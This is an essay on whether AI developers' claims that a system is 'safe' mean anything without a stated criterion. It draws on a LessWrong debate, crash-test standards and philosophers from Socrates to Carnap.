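# Can "safe" mean anything without a stated criterion? Catastrophic harm and AI developers' safety claims

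## What is the disagreement about the word "safe"?

In ordinary speech, calling a ladder or a medicine safe means roughly that it is unlikely to hurt anyone, and speakers rarely specify how unlikely or what kind of harm. Engineers and regulators usually tie the word to a written test that a product can pass or fail. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) also call their systems safe, often before anyone has agreed on such a test. Some critics argue that these claims are incoherent because nobody has said what would count as unsafe. Their opponents answer that speakers already share a fair idea of what "unsafe" means, and that nobody needs a document to see that something that kills most life on earth is unsafe.

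Both views appear in an online exchange that began with David Manheim's *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* (2023), posted on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Manheim wanted to correct what he saw as a confusion among people outside the field of AI safety. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum, dates the post 2 May 2023 and lists 27 comments. Manheim answered many of them himself, and his position changed as he did so.

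### The argument from the metal rod

Manheim starts from how engineers work: they write a specification, build the system, verify and validate it, and then deploy it. Verification means checking that a system meets its design requirements. This presupposes a requirement, "at least an implicit one", that the system could fail to meet.

His example is a metal rod. An engineer can rate a rod for a maximum weight, a length of time and a range of temperatures, and then test it. The rod fails if it does not stay within set limits at a given temperature and load. The same rod may pass for one temperature range and fail for another. Whether it passes therefore always depends on the particular use, and the requirements come from the larger machine that the rod goes into.

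According to Manheim, language models, the AI programs that produce text, have nothing like this. Their possible uses are varied and uncertain, people keep finding new kinds of failure, and no specification sets out what a model must do, what it must not do, or where people should not use it. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model, can at best check for kinds of failure that somebody already knows about. He concludes that without a safety standard, exploring or verifying a model's safety is "meaningless", and this claim started the disagreement. He adds that a model is unsafe if its developer releases it without a clear indication of what people can safely use it for, verification that it passed a relevant standard, and an instruction not to use it elsewhere.

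The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the premise about verification. The premise calls only for some requirement, even an unwritten one. The conclusion goes much further and calls for a standard, ideally one that people agree is sufficient for a specific application. The rod example shows what a good specification looks like, but not that calling rods strong or weak was meaningless before anyone wrote one.

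If nobody can meaningfully call an unspecified model safe, it is hard to see how Manheim can meaningfully call it unsafe either. He seems to use "unsafe" to mean "not shown to be safe". That might be a sensible rule for a regulator, but it is a poor account of what the word means.

### Bears, a nonsense word and the end of most life

A commenter with the username benwr disputed the claim about standards, using the example of a grizzly bear. There is no explicit standard for whether a grizzly is safe, only guidelines for dealing with bears and information about how they typically act. It still makes sense to talk about the situations in which a grizzly is safe. A simple web page poses a problem for the other half of Manheim's conclusion. Its maker will usually have published no list of safe uses and passed no test, but it would be strange to call the page unsafe for that reason.

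benwr offered a simpler test in place of a standard. It is enough to call a thing unsafe if it reliably causes serious harm to people who interact with it, and safe if it reliably causes no harm. There will be edge cases, such as a thing that occasionally does minor harm. benwr treats whether anybody knows that the thing is safe as a separate question.

Manheim took this as a concession, because someone who can say that a thing will reliably cause serious harm already has a very clear understanding of how it would be unsafe, and a way to check. He said he was pointing out a "logical necessity", not setting a requirement: people who have no idea what would make a thing unsafe cannot determine whether it is. He illustrated this with a made-up word. If somebody calls a thing "qwrgz", nobody can agree or disagree; listeners can only ask what the speaker means. He thought people who call an AI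 system safe without ever stating any idea of what they would call unsafe leave their listeners in much the same position.

benwr did not accept the comparison. People have a "somewhat-shared set of criteria" in mind when they talk about safety, and they have nothing of the kind for "qwrgz". If a thing kills 99% of life on earth over ten years, almost everyone would agree that it is unsafe, and nobody has to do any further specification work first. "Almost everyone" is a guess here, though it is not easy to imagine who would dissent. The example does break the analogy. No event, however extreme, would lead a roomful of strangers to agree that something was qwrgz.

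benwr then gave some ground. Some people plainly use "safe" in a less clear-cut way, and the example was Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, calling the company's GPT-4 the "safest model yet". (benwr added a mocking trademark sign and cited no source; what OpenAI actually said about the model is a separate matter.) Statements like that, benwr agreed, come much closer to being meaningless.

A different commenter in the same thread came at the word "meaningless" from the side of evidence. The lack of a standard may make testing less definitive and less useful, this commenter argued, but people can recognise some kinds of unsafe behaviour when they see it, and they can try to provoke it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, had red-teamed GPT-4 and had not got it to do anything dangerous. Suppose GPT-4 were easy to turn into something aggressive and powerful. Then ARC would have been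 more likely to catch it. In the notation of probability,

P(ARC finds nothing | danger is hard to trigger) > P(ARC finds nothing | danger is easy to trigger),

and whenever an inequality of this form holds, the observation on the left of the bar raises the probability of the first hypothesis relative to the second. By how much depends on how hard the testers tried and on how much they would have recognised. But they need no published definition of danger for the inequality to hold. They only need to be able to tell dangerous behaviour from harmless behaviour when it is in front of them. This does more damage to Manheim's original wording than the bear does, because it describes a check with no standard behind it that ought to change a reasonable person's mind.

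It need not change anyone's mind much. Another commenter called ARC's result impressive for a new AI model but unimpressive by the standards of any other field, and compared it to a carmaker proving that the entertainment system never takes control and drives the car off a cliff. Manheim mostly agreed, and added that carmakers can't be counted on to isolate the entertainment system from the driving controls correctly.

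### How far Manheim gave way

Manheim conceded a good deal to commenters. He told benwr that people should demand standards of AI companies, but that the lack of one was "not the fundamental issue". Another commenter imagined two identical cars with identical metal rods, where a safety standard exists for only one of the rods. The commenter argued that most people would call the cars equally safe, even though using the rod without a standard would be foolish. Manheim replied that his key point had been about people's claims and their confidence in them, and admitted that he had communicated this less well than he had hoped.

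benwr put the same thought more generally: some things are safe despite our ignorance, and some are unsafe despite our ignorance. Manheim agreed and offered a new title. In substance it holds that if nobody can reasonably claim that a system is unsafe in some specific way, nobody can claim that it is safe in that way either, "because what does that even mean?" benwr found this easier to agree with, and rightly. The old title was about what systems can be, and on a literal reading it is false, since a thing too feeble to hurt anyone is about as safe as things get. The new one is about what people can claim.

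Manheim also set a low standard for what counts as an idea of "unsafe". The commenter who had brought up ARC objected that people have only vague ideas of what could go wrong with AI, and nothing as crisp as a rod failing under a specific load. Manheim answered that a vague description allows for a vague idea of safety, and that even this would be far better than the current state of affairs. On the 99% example, he said he did not see the distinction benwr was drawing. He argued that if almost everyone would agree that such a system is unsafe, then there is an informal but concrete way for it to be unsafe, and a person with clear reason to believe it will not be unsafe in that way can call it safe without confusion.

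He was less forthcoming about testing. He told one critic that he had said nothing against red-teaming or "evals" (tests of what a model can and will do) and thought both were a great idea. The critic pointed to the post's sentence about exploring or verifying a model's safety, which on any normal reading covers both.

Manheim maintained throughout that the people who build and promote AI systems do not base their safety claims on any account of how those systems could fail. He suspected that when outsiders call a model safe, they often mean only that nobody has yet convinced them it will fail and hurt someone. benwr never disputed that some people use the word this way.

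### Harm, risk, threshold, criterion, standard

The thread is heated partly because the participants use "standard", "requirements", "criteria" and "a clear idea" interchangeably. Car crash tests are a good example of how these differ.

**Harm** is damage to people, property or the environment, such as a passenger's broken ribs. People dispute which other kinds count, as they did in the LessWrong thread. One commenter suggested that safety for a building means not collapsing, while safety for a system that works with language includes every type of harm. Manheim answered that construction safety includes everything from radon and air quality to the size and accessibility of fire exits. He was right about buildings, but the commenter still had a point, because builders have had a long time to list the relevant harms.

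**Risk** combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a bruise is a smaller risk than the same chance of death. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reports that for teenagers and adults who wear seatbelts, the back seat of a car is now riskier than the front, and gives a figure of 46%. The comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body that crash-tests cars, which found that carmakers had improved protection more in the front than in the rear. The IIHS still recommends the back seat for younger children, largely because of the danger from frontal airbags, so which seat is safer depends on the passenger.

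A parent who knows that one seat is 46% riskier than another still can't tell whether either is safe. The parent also needs a **threshold**, the level of risk above which a thing no longer counts as safe, because both seats could be on the same side of the threshold.

A **criterion** is a stated condition that settles whether a word applies to a thing. For example, a tester could adopt the criterion that a safe belt must keep the dummy's head from hitting the seat in front. benwr used "criteria" more loosely, for judgements that people share and that somebody could state as criteria.

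A **standard** is a published set of criteria and tests that a product must pass for a given use. To win one of the IIHS's safety awards, a car has to do well in a test where a machine pulls it into a barrier at 40 miles per hour. An adult-size dummy sits in the front and, since 2022, a smaller one sits behind it. The IIHS made the test stricter in 2024, and Michigan Public (2026) reports that 20% fewer vehicles qualified for the awards under the new version. A car that earned an award under the old test but missed it under the new one protects its passengers as well as before. The IIHS revised the test because field data had already shown that back-seat safety lagged, so people could tell something was wrong before any criterion in the test covered it.

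### Four questions that the exchange runs together

Manheim and his critics were often answering different questions. At least four are in play:

1. Does the word "safe" mean anything when somebody applies it to this thing?
2. Is the thing in fact safe?
3. Does anyone know whether it is?
4. Is this particular speaker entitled to say that it is?

The original title of Manheim's post seems to answer the question about what "safe" means. His account of verification is about knowing whether a system is safe, and his complaint about developers is about whether they are entitled to say it is. benwr's bear example concerns both what "safe" means and whether something is in fact safe.

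The bear example also shows how the answers can differ, because a speaker can make a meaningful and true claim of safety without being entitled to make it. A hiker sees a grizzly asleep on the far side of a valley and tells his children that it is safe to walk on. They understand him without being given a standard for safety around bears. If the bear has just eaten and will sleep until the family has gone, his claim is true, and a ranger who has followed this bear for years may even know that it is true. But the hiker has never seen a grizzly before and is guessing, so he is not entitled to say it.

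With the rod the answers can separate in other places. Take two rods of identical strength, one with test results and one with no papers at all. Both will hold the load. The engineer who installs the first knows this, and the engineer who installs the second is hoping. Now take a third rod, which passes every test in the relevant standard and then cracks because of a vibration that the standard does not cover. By the normal rules of the profession the engineer was entitled to call it safe, and it was not safe. (Hence the objection, which also came up in the thread, that somebody has to judge whether the standard itself is reasonable.)

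The question about meaning comes before the others because, if "safe" meant nothing when applied to a language model, there would be nothing for anyone to know or be entitled to claim. The charge of incoherence attracts critics partly because it would let them dismiss a developer's claim without looking at the evidence. But a missing standard is mainly a problem for knowledge and entitlement, and the examples of the bear and the two equal rods show that it doesn't imply a missing meaning. A developer, like the hiker, can still use a word that everyone understands and turn out to be right without having had grounds for the claim. To show that this has happened, a critic has to look at what the developer tested and what the claim was supposed to rule out.

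## Does a word need a stated criterion to mean something?

The bear and the two rods are only examples, and a critic could reply that people talk loosely about bears too. Philosophers have given more general reasons to think that someone who calls a thing safe but can't say what would count as safe has said nothing. The oldest goes back to Socrates, and the most demanding comes from the physicist Percy Bridgman.

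### Socrates asks for a definition

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates meets Euthyphro, who is prosecuting his own father for murder. A labourer on the family farm had killed a servant in a drunken rage. The father tied the labourer up, threw him in a ditch and sent to Athens for religious advice, but the labourer died of cold and hunger before the messenger returned. Euthyphro's relatives think it impious for a son to bring such a case, but he is certain that it is pious and claims exact knowledge of these matters.

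In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks Euthyphro what piety is, and Euthyphro gives what he is doing now as an example. Socrates rejects this answer because he wants the one feature that makes every pious act pious, so that he can judge any act by it. He points out that people can settle a disagreement about number by calculating and one about weight by weighing, but have no such method for disagreements about what is just, which turn them into enemies. A definition would give them a method, and a definition of "safe" has the same appeal when people disagree about whether an AI model is safe.

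Euthyphro next suggests that piety is what the gods love. Socrates points out that the gods quarrel, so the two men change the definition to what all the gods love. Socrates then asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether acts are pious because the gods love them. Euthyphro picks the first option, and so has to admit that he has described something that happens to pious acts without saying what piety is.

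The same question applies to benwr's remark, in the exchange over *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, that almost everyone would call something unsafe if it killed 99% of life on earth. Presumably they would call it unsafe because of the deaths, and their agreement doesn't make it unsafe. But the agreement does suggest that they are all responding to the same thing, and Socrates would expect someone to be able to say what that is.

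### Ayer: some observation has to matter

The logical positivists of the 1920s and 1930s wanted to get rid of sentences that look like statements of fact but aren't. Ayer's *Language, Truth and Logic* gave English readers the best-known version of their view. Ayer held that a sentence is factually significant to a person only if that person knows which observations would lead him to accept or reject it. If the sentence is consistent with every assumption about his future experience, for him it is a tautology (true by its form alone) or a "pseudo-proposition".

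Ayer relaxed the demand in two ways. First, the observation only has to be possible in principle. When he wrote, no rocket could take anyone to the far side of the moon to look for mountains, but he knew what a visitor would have to see. Second, the observation only has to be relevant to whether the statement is true or false, without settling the matter. No finite number of poisonings proves that arsenic is always poisonous, so demanding conclusive proof would make ordinary science meaningless. Rudolf Carnap, another positivist, argued similarly in *Testability and Meaning* that a sentence yields endless predictions, so testers can never finish verifying it but can gradually confirm it.

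In the notation of probability, which is a modern gloss and not Ayer's own, a statement S has to satisfy

P(O | S) ≠ P(O | not S)

for at least one possible observation O. Suppose a developer calls a system safe and would go on calling it safe whatever happened, through any number of injuries and failed tests. By Ayer's test the developer has stated no fact. This is the best version of the charge of incoherence, and it is a fair charge against anyone who really talks like that.

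But the test doesn't require a stated criterion. Ayer uses "Arsenic is poisonous" as an example of a sentence that plainly makes sense, and it is a claim about what is unsafe. People understood it for centuries before any toxicologist measured a lethal dose.

Ayer also had trouble stating his test exactly. One version says that S is factual if S and some further premise Q together entail an observation that Q alone does not. Suppose S is "the model is qwrgz", using Manheim's nonsense word, and Q is "if the model is qwrgz, the kettle is hot". Together they entail that the kettle is hot, and Q alone does not, so the nonsense statement counts as factual. Stanfield (2013), on a philosophy blog, collects Ayer's second thoughts, including his admission that this version counts any statement as factual. Ayer had also come to think that most empirical propositions are "in some degree vague", and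 that no exact set of observations follows from a statement about a material thing. If so, a statement can be open to evidence without being precise, which is roughly what benwr needs.

### Bridgman: the concept is the measurement

The positivists required only that a check be logically possible, but operationalists, as the encyclopedia entry *Verifiability Principle* explains, required an actual procedure. Bridgman (1927), the founder of operationalism, argued in *The Logic of Modern Physics* that a concept is nothing more than a set of operations. On this view, the "length" of a house means only the result of laying a measuring rod along it, marking where the rod ends, moving the rod up to the mark and counting.

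Bridgman had practical reasons for thinking this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he produced pressures in his Harvard laboratory nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and every known gauge broke down. He had to invent new ones and ask what "pressure" meant where nobody could measure it. Einstein's theory of relativity impressed him for a similar reason. Einstein asked how anyone would check whether two distant events happen at the same time, and found that the answer depends on how the observer is moving. Physicists had assumed the answer was the same for every observer, and Bridgman thought they could have avoided the shock of learning otherwise by asking Einstein's question sooner.

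On Bridgman's view, the distance to a star and the distance to a goalpost are strictly different concepts, because nobody can lay a rod end to end as far as a star. He allowed them to share a name if the two ways of measuring give the same answer wherever both work. He said that in regions no experiment has reached, concepts are "undefined and meaningless".

This is about as much support as a critic of AI safety claims could hope for. A crash test gives "safe" a definite meaning for cars, but its results can't be checked for agreement with those of a language model test, because nothing can take both. Bridgman warned that "our verbal machinery has no built-in cutoff", so people can keep using a word long after they have run out of ways to measure what it stands for.

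Taken literally, though, the doctrine can't be right. It implies that when the IIHS made its crash test stricter, it replaced one concept of back-seat safety with another. The testers obviously thought they were getting better at measuring the same thing. Bridgman's own pressure gauges raise the same difficulty. He could check a new gauge against an old one in the range where both worked. Above that range, two new gauges might disagree, and anyone who asks which is right assumes that the pressure has a value independent of either gauge.

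The psychologist B. F. Skinner wrote in *Cumulative Record* that Bridgman's claim "cannot be taken literally", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers generally reject operationalism. It also says it is doubtful that Bridgman ever meant to offer a universal theory of meaning. His warning about applying old words in new domains doesn't depend on such a theory.

### Geach on what people know before they can define it

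The usual reply to Socrates comes from the philosopher Peter Geach, whom Wolfsdorf (2004) quotes at length in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*. Geach accused Plato's Socrates of holding both that nobody knows he is using a term correctly unless he can give a general criterion for it, and that examples are no use for finding out what the term means. Anyone who holds both views cannot begin to test a proposed definition, because he needs cases he already recognises to test it against. Geach called the combination a fallacy and observed that people "know heaps of things" without being able to define the words they use to say them.

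Geach then described when a discussion can make progress. If people broadly agree on which things a word applies to, they can look for a criterion that fits. If they agree on a criterion, they can check whether it covers a given example. If they agree on neither, they can't even tell whether they mean the same thing, and he thought such a discussion futile. People arguing about "qwrgz" are in that position, but people arguing about "safe" can agree on many examples.

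Scholars disagree about whether Socrates committed the "Socratic fallacy". Wolfsdorf thinks the dialogues commit him to the principle that a person who doesn't know what courage, piety or beauty is can't know whether anything is an instance of it. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith, whom Wolfsdorf criticises, think Socrates held that a person needs the definition to judge such matters in general but may know a few instances without it. William Prior, in *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"*, defends Plato by arguing that he thought anyone who claims to know something owes an explanation. On this reading, nobody can know that an example is genuine before having the general account, but examples may still help in the search for one.

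On all of these readings, the dispute is about knowledge. Wolfsdorf says that Socrates is not interested in the meanings of words, and notes that Socrates never wonders whether he and his companion mean the same thing by "justice". The *Euthyphro* therefore supports the claim that a developer without a definition of "safe" doesn't know whether its system is safe, at least if the system is an awkward case, as Euthyphro's father was, but it doesn't support the claim that the word is meaningless without a definition.

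### Games, paces and gold

Ludwig Wittgenstein challenged the assumption that things with the same name must have a feature in common. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) he tells the reader to look at board games, card games and ball games and see whether they all share one. Many have winners and losers, but a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it isn't trying to beat anybody. The similarities overlap, like those between members of a family. People explain what a game is by describing a few and adding that these and similar things are games. Wittgenstein says anyone can draw a boundary around the word for a special purpose, but it was usable before that, just as people could measure a field in paces before anyone defined a pace as 75 centimetres.

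Wittgenstein was arguing against the logician Gottlob Frege, who had compared a concept to an area and said that an area without clear boundaries is not an area at all. Wittgenstein replies with the example of a person who points and says "Stand roughly here". The instruction sets no exact boundary, but it works, and he adds that "inexact" does not mean "unusable".

Whether an instruction like Wittgenstein's "Stand roughly there" works depends on its purpose. A photographer can say it to a tourist, see that his face is in shadow and wave him to the left. A demolition engineer about to set off a charge needs to give a distance in metres, because nobody will get a chance to correct a mistake. Wittgenstein would accept this, since the engineer is drawing a boundary for a special purpose. His examples show that "safe" can be useful without a stated criterion, but not that it is enough for every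 purpose.

Hilary Putnam, in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), argued that people can mean something by a word without being able to apply it reliably. Most buyers of gold rings couldn't tell gold from a good imitation, but they still mean gold by "gold" because they rely on others in their community who can. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. He even thought that another metal that would have fooled Archimedes was not gold in Archimedes's own sense of the word, although no expert at the time could have shown it.

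This fits "safe" only in part. A driver who calls a bridge safe does rely on engineers, much as the ring buyer relies on jewellers. But gold has an atomic number, and whether a ring is made of gold doesn't depend on what anyone wants it for. Shapiro and Roberts (2019) point out in *Open Texture and Analyticity* that many of our other classifications do depend on a purpose. Cooks, for example, group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists group them with oranges. "Safe" looks more like the cook's kind of classification. Engineers can discover how likely a bridge is to fall, but they can't discover in the same way what likelihood is too high. With a new kind of machine, there may also be no experts yet who can tell the safe ones from the unsafe ones.

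### Cases first or rule first?

Roderick Chisholm described the general form of this dispute in *The Problem of the Criterion* (1973). Someone sorting apples into good and bad needs a test for good apples, but to check that the test works, he must already have sorted some. Chisholm was concerned with the same problem about knowledge, where we ask what we know and how we decide whether we know it. **Particularists** start with clear cases of knowledge and look for a rule that fits them, while **methodists** start with a rule and accept whatever cases it delivers. Sceptics say that each question can be answered only after the other, so neither can be answered.

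Chisholm was a particularist. He thought methodists pick their rule arbitrarily, and that some of their rules exclude things we obviously know. He also admitted that his own answer begs the question, as he thought every answer does.

In the dispute about "safe", benwr looks like a particularist, with grizzlies and dead planets as the clear cases. Manheim looks like a methodist, since he asks in his post for a standard before anyone tests a model. These labels fit only roughly. benwr also offered a general test, reliable harm, which is where methodists are supposed to start. Manheim eventually accepted that a vague idea of failure was enough, which a methodist shouldn't do. By the end of the thread he was closer to Ayer, and wanted developers to say what could count against their claims. The larger mismatch is that Chisholm asks how people know things, whereas half of the LessWrong argument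 was about whether a word means anything.

One of the commenters made Chisholm's point against methodists without mentioning him. People write safety standards to get things that are safe in the ordinary sense, and a standard is bad if it lets through things any layperson would call unsafe. But nobody could judge a standard bad in this way if the ordinary sense were incoherent. Whoever writes the standard needs some cases to check it against, so the particularist has the stronger argument about whether meaning or criterion comes first.

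### When a new kind of thing turns up

The particularist still has to say what happens when a thing resembles none of the clear cases. Friedrich Waismann, who had been one of the positivists, took up that problem in 1945. Shapiro and Roberts define his notion of **open texture** this way: a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts about the world determine whether the word applies. In Waismann's example, somebody goes next door, sees a cat, strokes it and makes it purr. Later the creature grows to a gigantic size, or comes back from the dead. English speakers' past use of the word "cat" does not determine whether this is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species.

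Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness, which better rules can reduce. If "tall" is too vague for some purpose, people can agree to call a man tall when he measures at least 1.835 metres. They can't do the same for open texture because they don't know in advance where the gap will appear. Shapiro and Roberts suggest that it often appears when something speakers had taken for granted stops being true. They borrow the example of "mother" from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. The word worked well as long as the same woman normally produced the egg, carried the child and raised it. Once medicine allowed these to be different women, the question of which one was the real mother no longer had an answer. Speakers can then decide how to apply the word, let it take on several senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother".

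Something like this has happened to "safe". In 1930 the chemist Thomas Midgley breathed in a new refrigerant and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable, unlike some of the gases then used in home refrigerators. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases of this family would damage the ozone layer. People had assumed that if a gas didn't hurt anyone in the room, it didn't hurt anyone else. Once that assumption failed, calling the gas "safe" without qualification was not much use, and it made more sense to say that it was safe in a kitchen but unsafe for the atmosphere.

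Hanoch Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, objects that Waismann doesn't properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. The objection has some force against the refrigerant example. The gas was destroying ozone whether or not anybody knew it, and a chemist in 1930 who had heard the whole story might simply have said, "Then it isn't safe." In that case, the meaning of "safe" already settled the question, and people only lacked information. The difference matters because more testing can supply missing information, but if there is a real gap in how a word is used, people have to decide how to fill it, and testing can't settle that. With an unfamiliar machine, it may be hard to tell at first which of the two problems we have.

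Open texture is a problem for methodists too. Margalit's *Open Texture* summarises the argument that nobody can foresee every situation, so no set of rules can settle how a word applies in all of them. Waismann inferred that nobody can conclusively verify statements containing such words, and used this against the stricter positivists. Open texture also means that a written criterion for "safe" will have gaps, and that the people who write it won't know where the gaps are.

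### Carnap's middle course

Carnap returned to inexact words in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), where he proposed **explication**, which means replacing an inexact word that people already use with an exact one for a particular purpose. Physicists did this when they moved from "warm" to temperature. Zoologists did it when they replaced the everyday word "fish", which had covered whales, with a narrower term that excluded them.

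Carnap gave four conditions for a good replacement:

1. It is similar enough to the old word that people can use it in most of the cases where they used the old one.
2. It has exact rules of use.
3. It is fruitful, which for an empirical concept means that it helps people state general laws.
4. It is as simple as the other conditions allow.

The similarity condition lets a Carnapian replacement overrule a clear case if the replacement is useful enough in other ways, which an admissible sharpening cannot do. Zoologists, for example, stopped counting whales as fish, though many people would have called a whale a clear example of one. But nobody would accept a definition of "safe" that included something that kills most of life on earth as a replacement for the ordinary word, even if the definition were exact and simple.

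Carnap thought a replacement for a word could be more or less satisfactory, but not right or wrong. He also said that before replacing a word, people should use examples and informal explanations to make it as clear as they can. So the method presupposes that the old word already means something, and a person who thinks "safe" is meaningless can't use it to explicate "safe".

The best-known objection is P. F. Strawson's. He said in 1963 that answering a question about an ordinary concept by introducing a scientific one changes the subject. A parent who asks whether the back seat is safe may feel the same on hearing a test score. Carnap's reasonable answer is that the replacement serves a stated purpose and the ordinary word remains available for everything else. Shapiro and Roberts give the example of lawyers who replace "home" with "domicile" and refer the reader to a statute. People who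 have no domicile under the statute can still talk meaningfully about going home. Shapiro and Roberts add that a technical term only has to be precise enough for its purpose, and that some open texture may remain.

### How far the clear cases reach

Even if "safe" needs no stated criterion to mean something, a speaker can still go wrong by confidently applying it to a thing unlike anything people have called safe before. The defences of undefined words all relied on background support: Geach's parties had examples they agreed on, the photographer could correct the tourist, and the ring buyer had a jeweller. People who talk about ladders have all of this support, but people who talk about a new kind of machine may have very little of it, however well the word works for ladders.

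"Unsafe" keeps its meaning better than "safe" when people apply it to something unfamiliar. If a device that nobody had heard of flattened a city, people would call it unsafe without hesitating, because they would understand the harm even if they knew nothing about the device. Calling a device safe is a claim about everything it might do, including things nobody has thought to list.

Philosophers have also attacked the appeal to clear cases. In the 1950s Antony Flew and others made this appeal in what came to be called the paradigm-case argument. People learn the phrase "of his own free will" from cases like that of a man who marries the woman he wants to marry, with nobody forcing him. Flew argued that if the phrase stands for such cases, it applies to this man, and so free will exists. The standard objection is that the same reasoning would prove that witches exist. Villagers could have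 taught their children the word "witch" by pointing at particular old women, and everyone could have agreed about the clear cases, even though none of the women was a witch.

The reply is that calling a woman a witch credits her with supernatural powers, which nobody could see by looking at her and which these women did not have. The argument works better for words that make no such hidden claim. Susan Stebbing had already shown this in *Philosophy and the Physicists* (1937), in answer to the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who suggested that a plank is not really solid because it is mostly empty space. She argued that people get their idea of "solid" from things like planks, so if a plank isn't solid, nobody knows what the word means.

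"Unsafe" is more like "solid" when it describes something that has already killed thousands. People can count the deaths without a theory, although they can be mistaken about the cause. "Safe" is a little more like "witch", because it includes a prediction that nobody can check by looking. Builders put asbestos into schools partly to protect children from fire, and for years it would have made a decent example for teaching someone what a safe material is.

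However, the villagers' mistake doesn't show that "witch" was meaningless. They said something false about those women, which they couldn't have done with a meaningless word. Likewise, anyone who told a parent that the asbestos ceiling was safe said something false, so "safe" meant something too.

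## How does "safe" get its meaning in ordinary speech?

Parents watching a small girl dig on a beach might say "the child is safe", "the beach is safe" or "the shovel is safe". The sentences have the same form, but the child is safe because nothing is likely to hurt her, while the beach and the shovel are safe because they are unlikely to hurt her. In *The Way We Think*, the cognitive scientists Fauconnier and Turner (2002) used these sentences to argue that "safe" doesn't stand for one property that all three share. Listeners have to think of "scenarios of danger appropriate for the noun and the context", and they understand that the danger is absent.

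A scenario of danger has a potential victim, a place and perhaps an instrument. When a child plays on a beach with a shovel, the child is the potential victim, the beach is the place and the shovel is the instrument. In another setting, the beach can be the potential victim. If a council refuses a company permission to build a hotel on the dunes, a campaigner can announce that the beach is safe, meaning safe from the development.

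Fauconnier and Turner go slightly too far when they deny that "safe" assigns a property at all. Once everyone knows which danger the speaker has in mind, such as drowning, "the beach is safe" is true or false of that beach, and a strong undertow makes it false. Their examples show only that the property changes from one sentence to the next. The same is true of "ready", since a cake and a runner can both be ready, but for different things.

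### Dolphins, sharks and tins of tuna

*Conceptual Blending, Form and Meaning* (2003) takes the point further. "Dolphin-safe" on a tin of tuna means that somebody took measures to avoid harming dolphins while catching the fish. "Shark-safe" swimming means that sharks can't attack the swimmers, and a "child-safe" room is free of the usual dangers to children. The grammar is identical in each case, so readers rely on what they know about fishing and sharks to work out that the dolphin is a possible victim and the shark a possible attacker.

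According to Fauconnier and Turner, a listener interprets "safe" by combining the actual situation, such as a boat catching tuna, with a general idea of danger, in which something harms somebody. The listener then pictures a specific harm, a dolphin dying in the net, and contrasts it with the actual situation, where the crew has prevented that harm. "Safe" expresses this contrast.

They also invent stranger cases. "Dolphin-safe diving" could describe divers who look for mines while dolphins protect them, or a style of diving that copies the way dolphins swim. A "safe dolphin" might be one that people protect, one that won't hurt anybody, or a robot decoy that lulls other dolphins into a trap. Some of these meanings are far-fetched, but a reader who is told the story behind each phrase can easily understand it.

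The paper presents these examples as part of a large theory of how the mind combines ideas, with suggestions about which groups of neurons are active, but the examples don't depend on that theory. Anyone can check them against their own understanding of English, and a linguist with a quite different theory of the mind would still have to explain them.

Fauconnier and Turner argue that a person who judges a phrase in isolation makes up a small context for it, normally the most familiar one, so the phrase only seems to have a meaning without context. This would explain why "safe" can seem to have one plain meaning. People who hear "shovels are safe" think of digging and don't notice that they have supplied this context.

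Listeners can fill in only what they already know. Phrases like "turtle-safe nets" follow a pattern that English speakers developed for endangered species, and someone who had never heard of concern about those species couldn't work out the meaning from the words alone.

### The places that context fills

"The beach is safe" leaves at least four things unstated. Listeners have to know who might get hurt, since a beach can be safe for adults and not for toddlers. They have to know what counts as normal use. People call a toy shovel safe for digging even though one child could hit another with it, but parents of a one-year-old also count chewing as a normal use. Listeners need some idea of which harms matter. A parent at the beach is thinking about drowning and broken glass, and probably not about a stained swimsuit. Finally, they need a threshold for acceptable risk, because people occasionally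 drown at even the best beaches.

These places fit into a simple schema:

x is safe in use U if, for every relevant harm h, P(h | x, U) ≤ t(h).

x is unsafe in use U if, for at least one relevant harm h, P(h | x, U) > t(h).

Here P(h | x, U) is the probability that harm h happens when somebody uses x in way U, and t(h) is the threshold for that harm. Each harm's description includes the victim, so "a toddler drowns" and "an adult drowns" are separate harms. For "the child is safe", x is the child, U is the situation she is in, and the harms are things that could happen to her.

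The more severe a harm is, the less likely it must be for people to call something safe. Parents may call a beach safe even if one visit in 50 ends in a grazed knee, but they accept almost no chance that a child will drown there.

The schema has a weakness when the list is long. Suppose a toy could injure a child in 100 different ways, each independent of the others and equally serious, and each with a probability of one in 1,000. If the threshold for each is one in 500, the toy passes every time. But the probability of at least one injury is

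1 − (0.999)^100 ≈ 0.095,

or nearly one in ten, and no parent would call that safe. The repair is to put a general entry on the list, such as "the toy injures the child in some way", with a threshold of its own. Ordinary speakers seem to do this without thinking about it. They ask whether the toy will hurt the child, and only start naming particular injuries when someone gives them a reason to.

### Why one harm is enough for "unsafe"

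"Unsafe" is easier to establish than "safe" because, in the schema, a thing is safe only if every harm stays within its threshold, and unsafe if at least one harm exceeds it. A mother who finds a nail sticking out of the shovel's handle can therefore call it unsafe at once, without knowing whether the paint contains lead. A father who wants to call the same shovel safe has to consider the nail, the paint and everything else that matters to them, and he is wrong if he misses a single harm that exceeds its threshold.

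In ordinary speech, calling something safe rules out only the relevant harms. For example, someone who calls a shovel safe isn't promising that a museum will never drop it on a visitor. People have so much experience with shovels that they rarely overlook an important harm when judging which ones are relevant.

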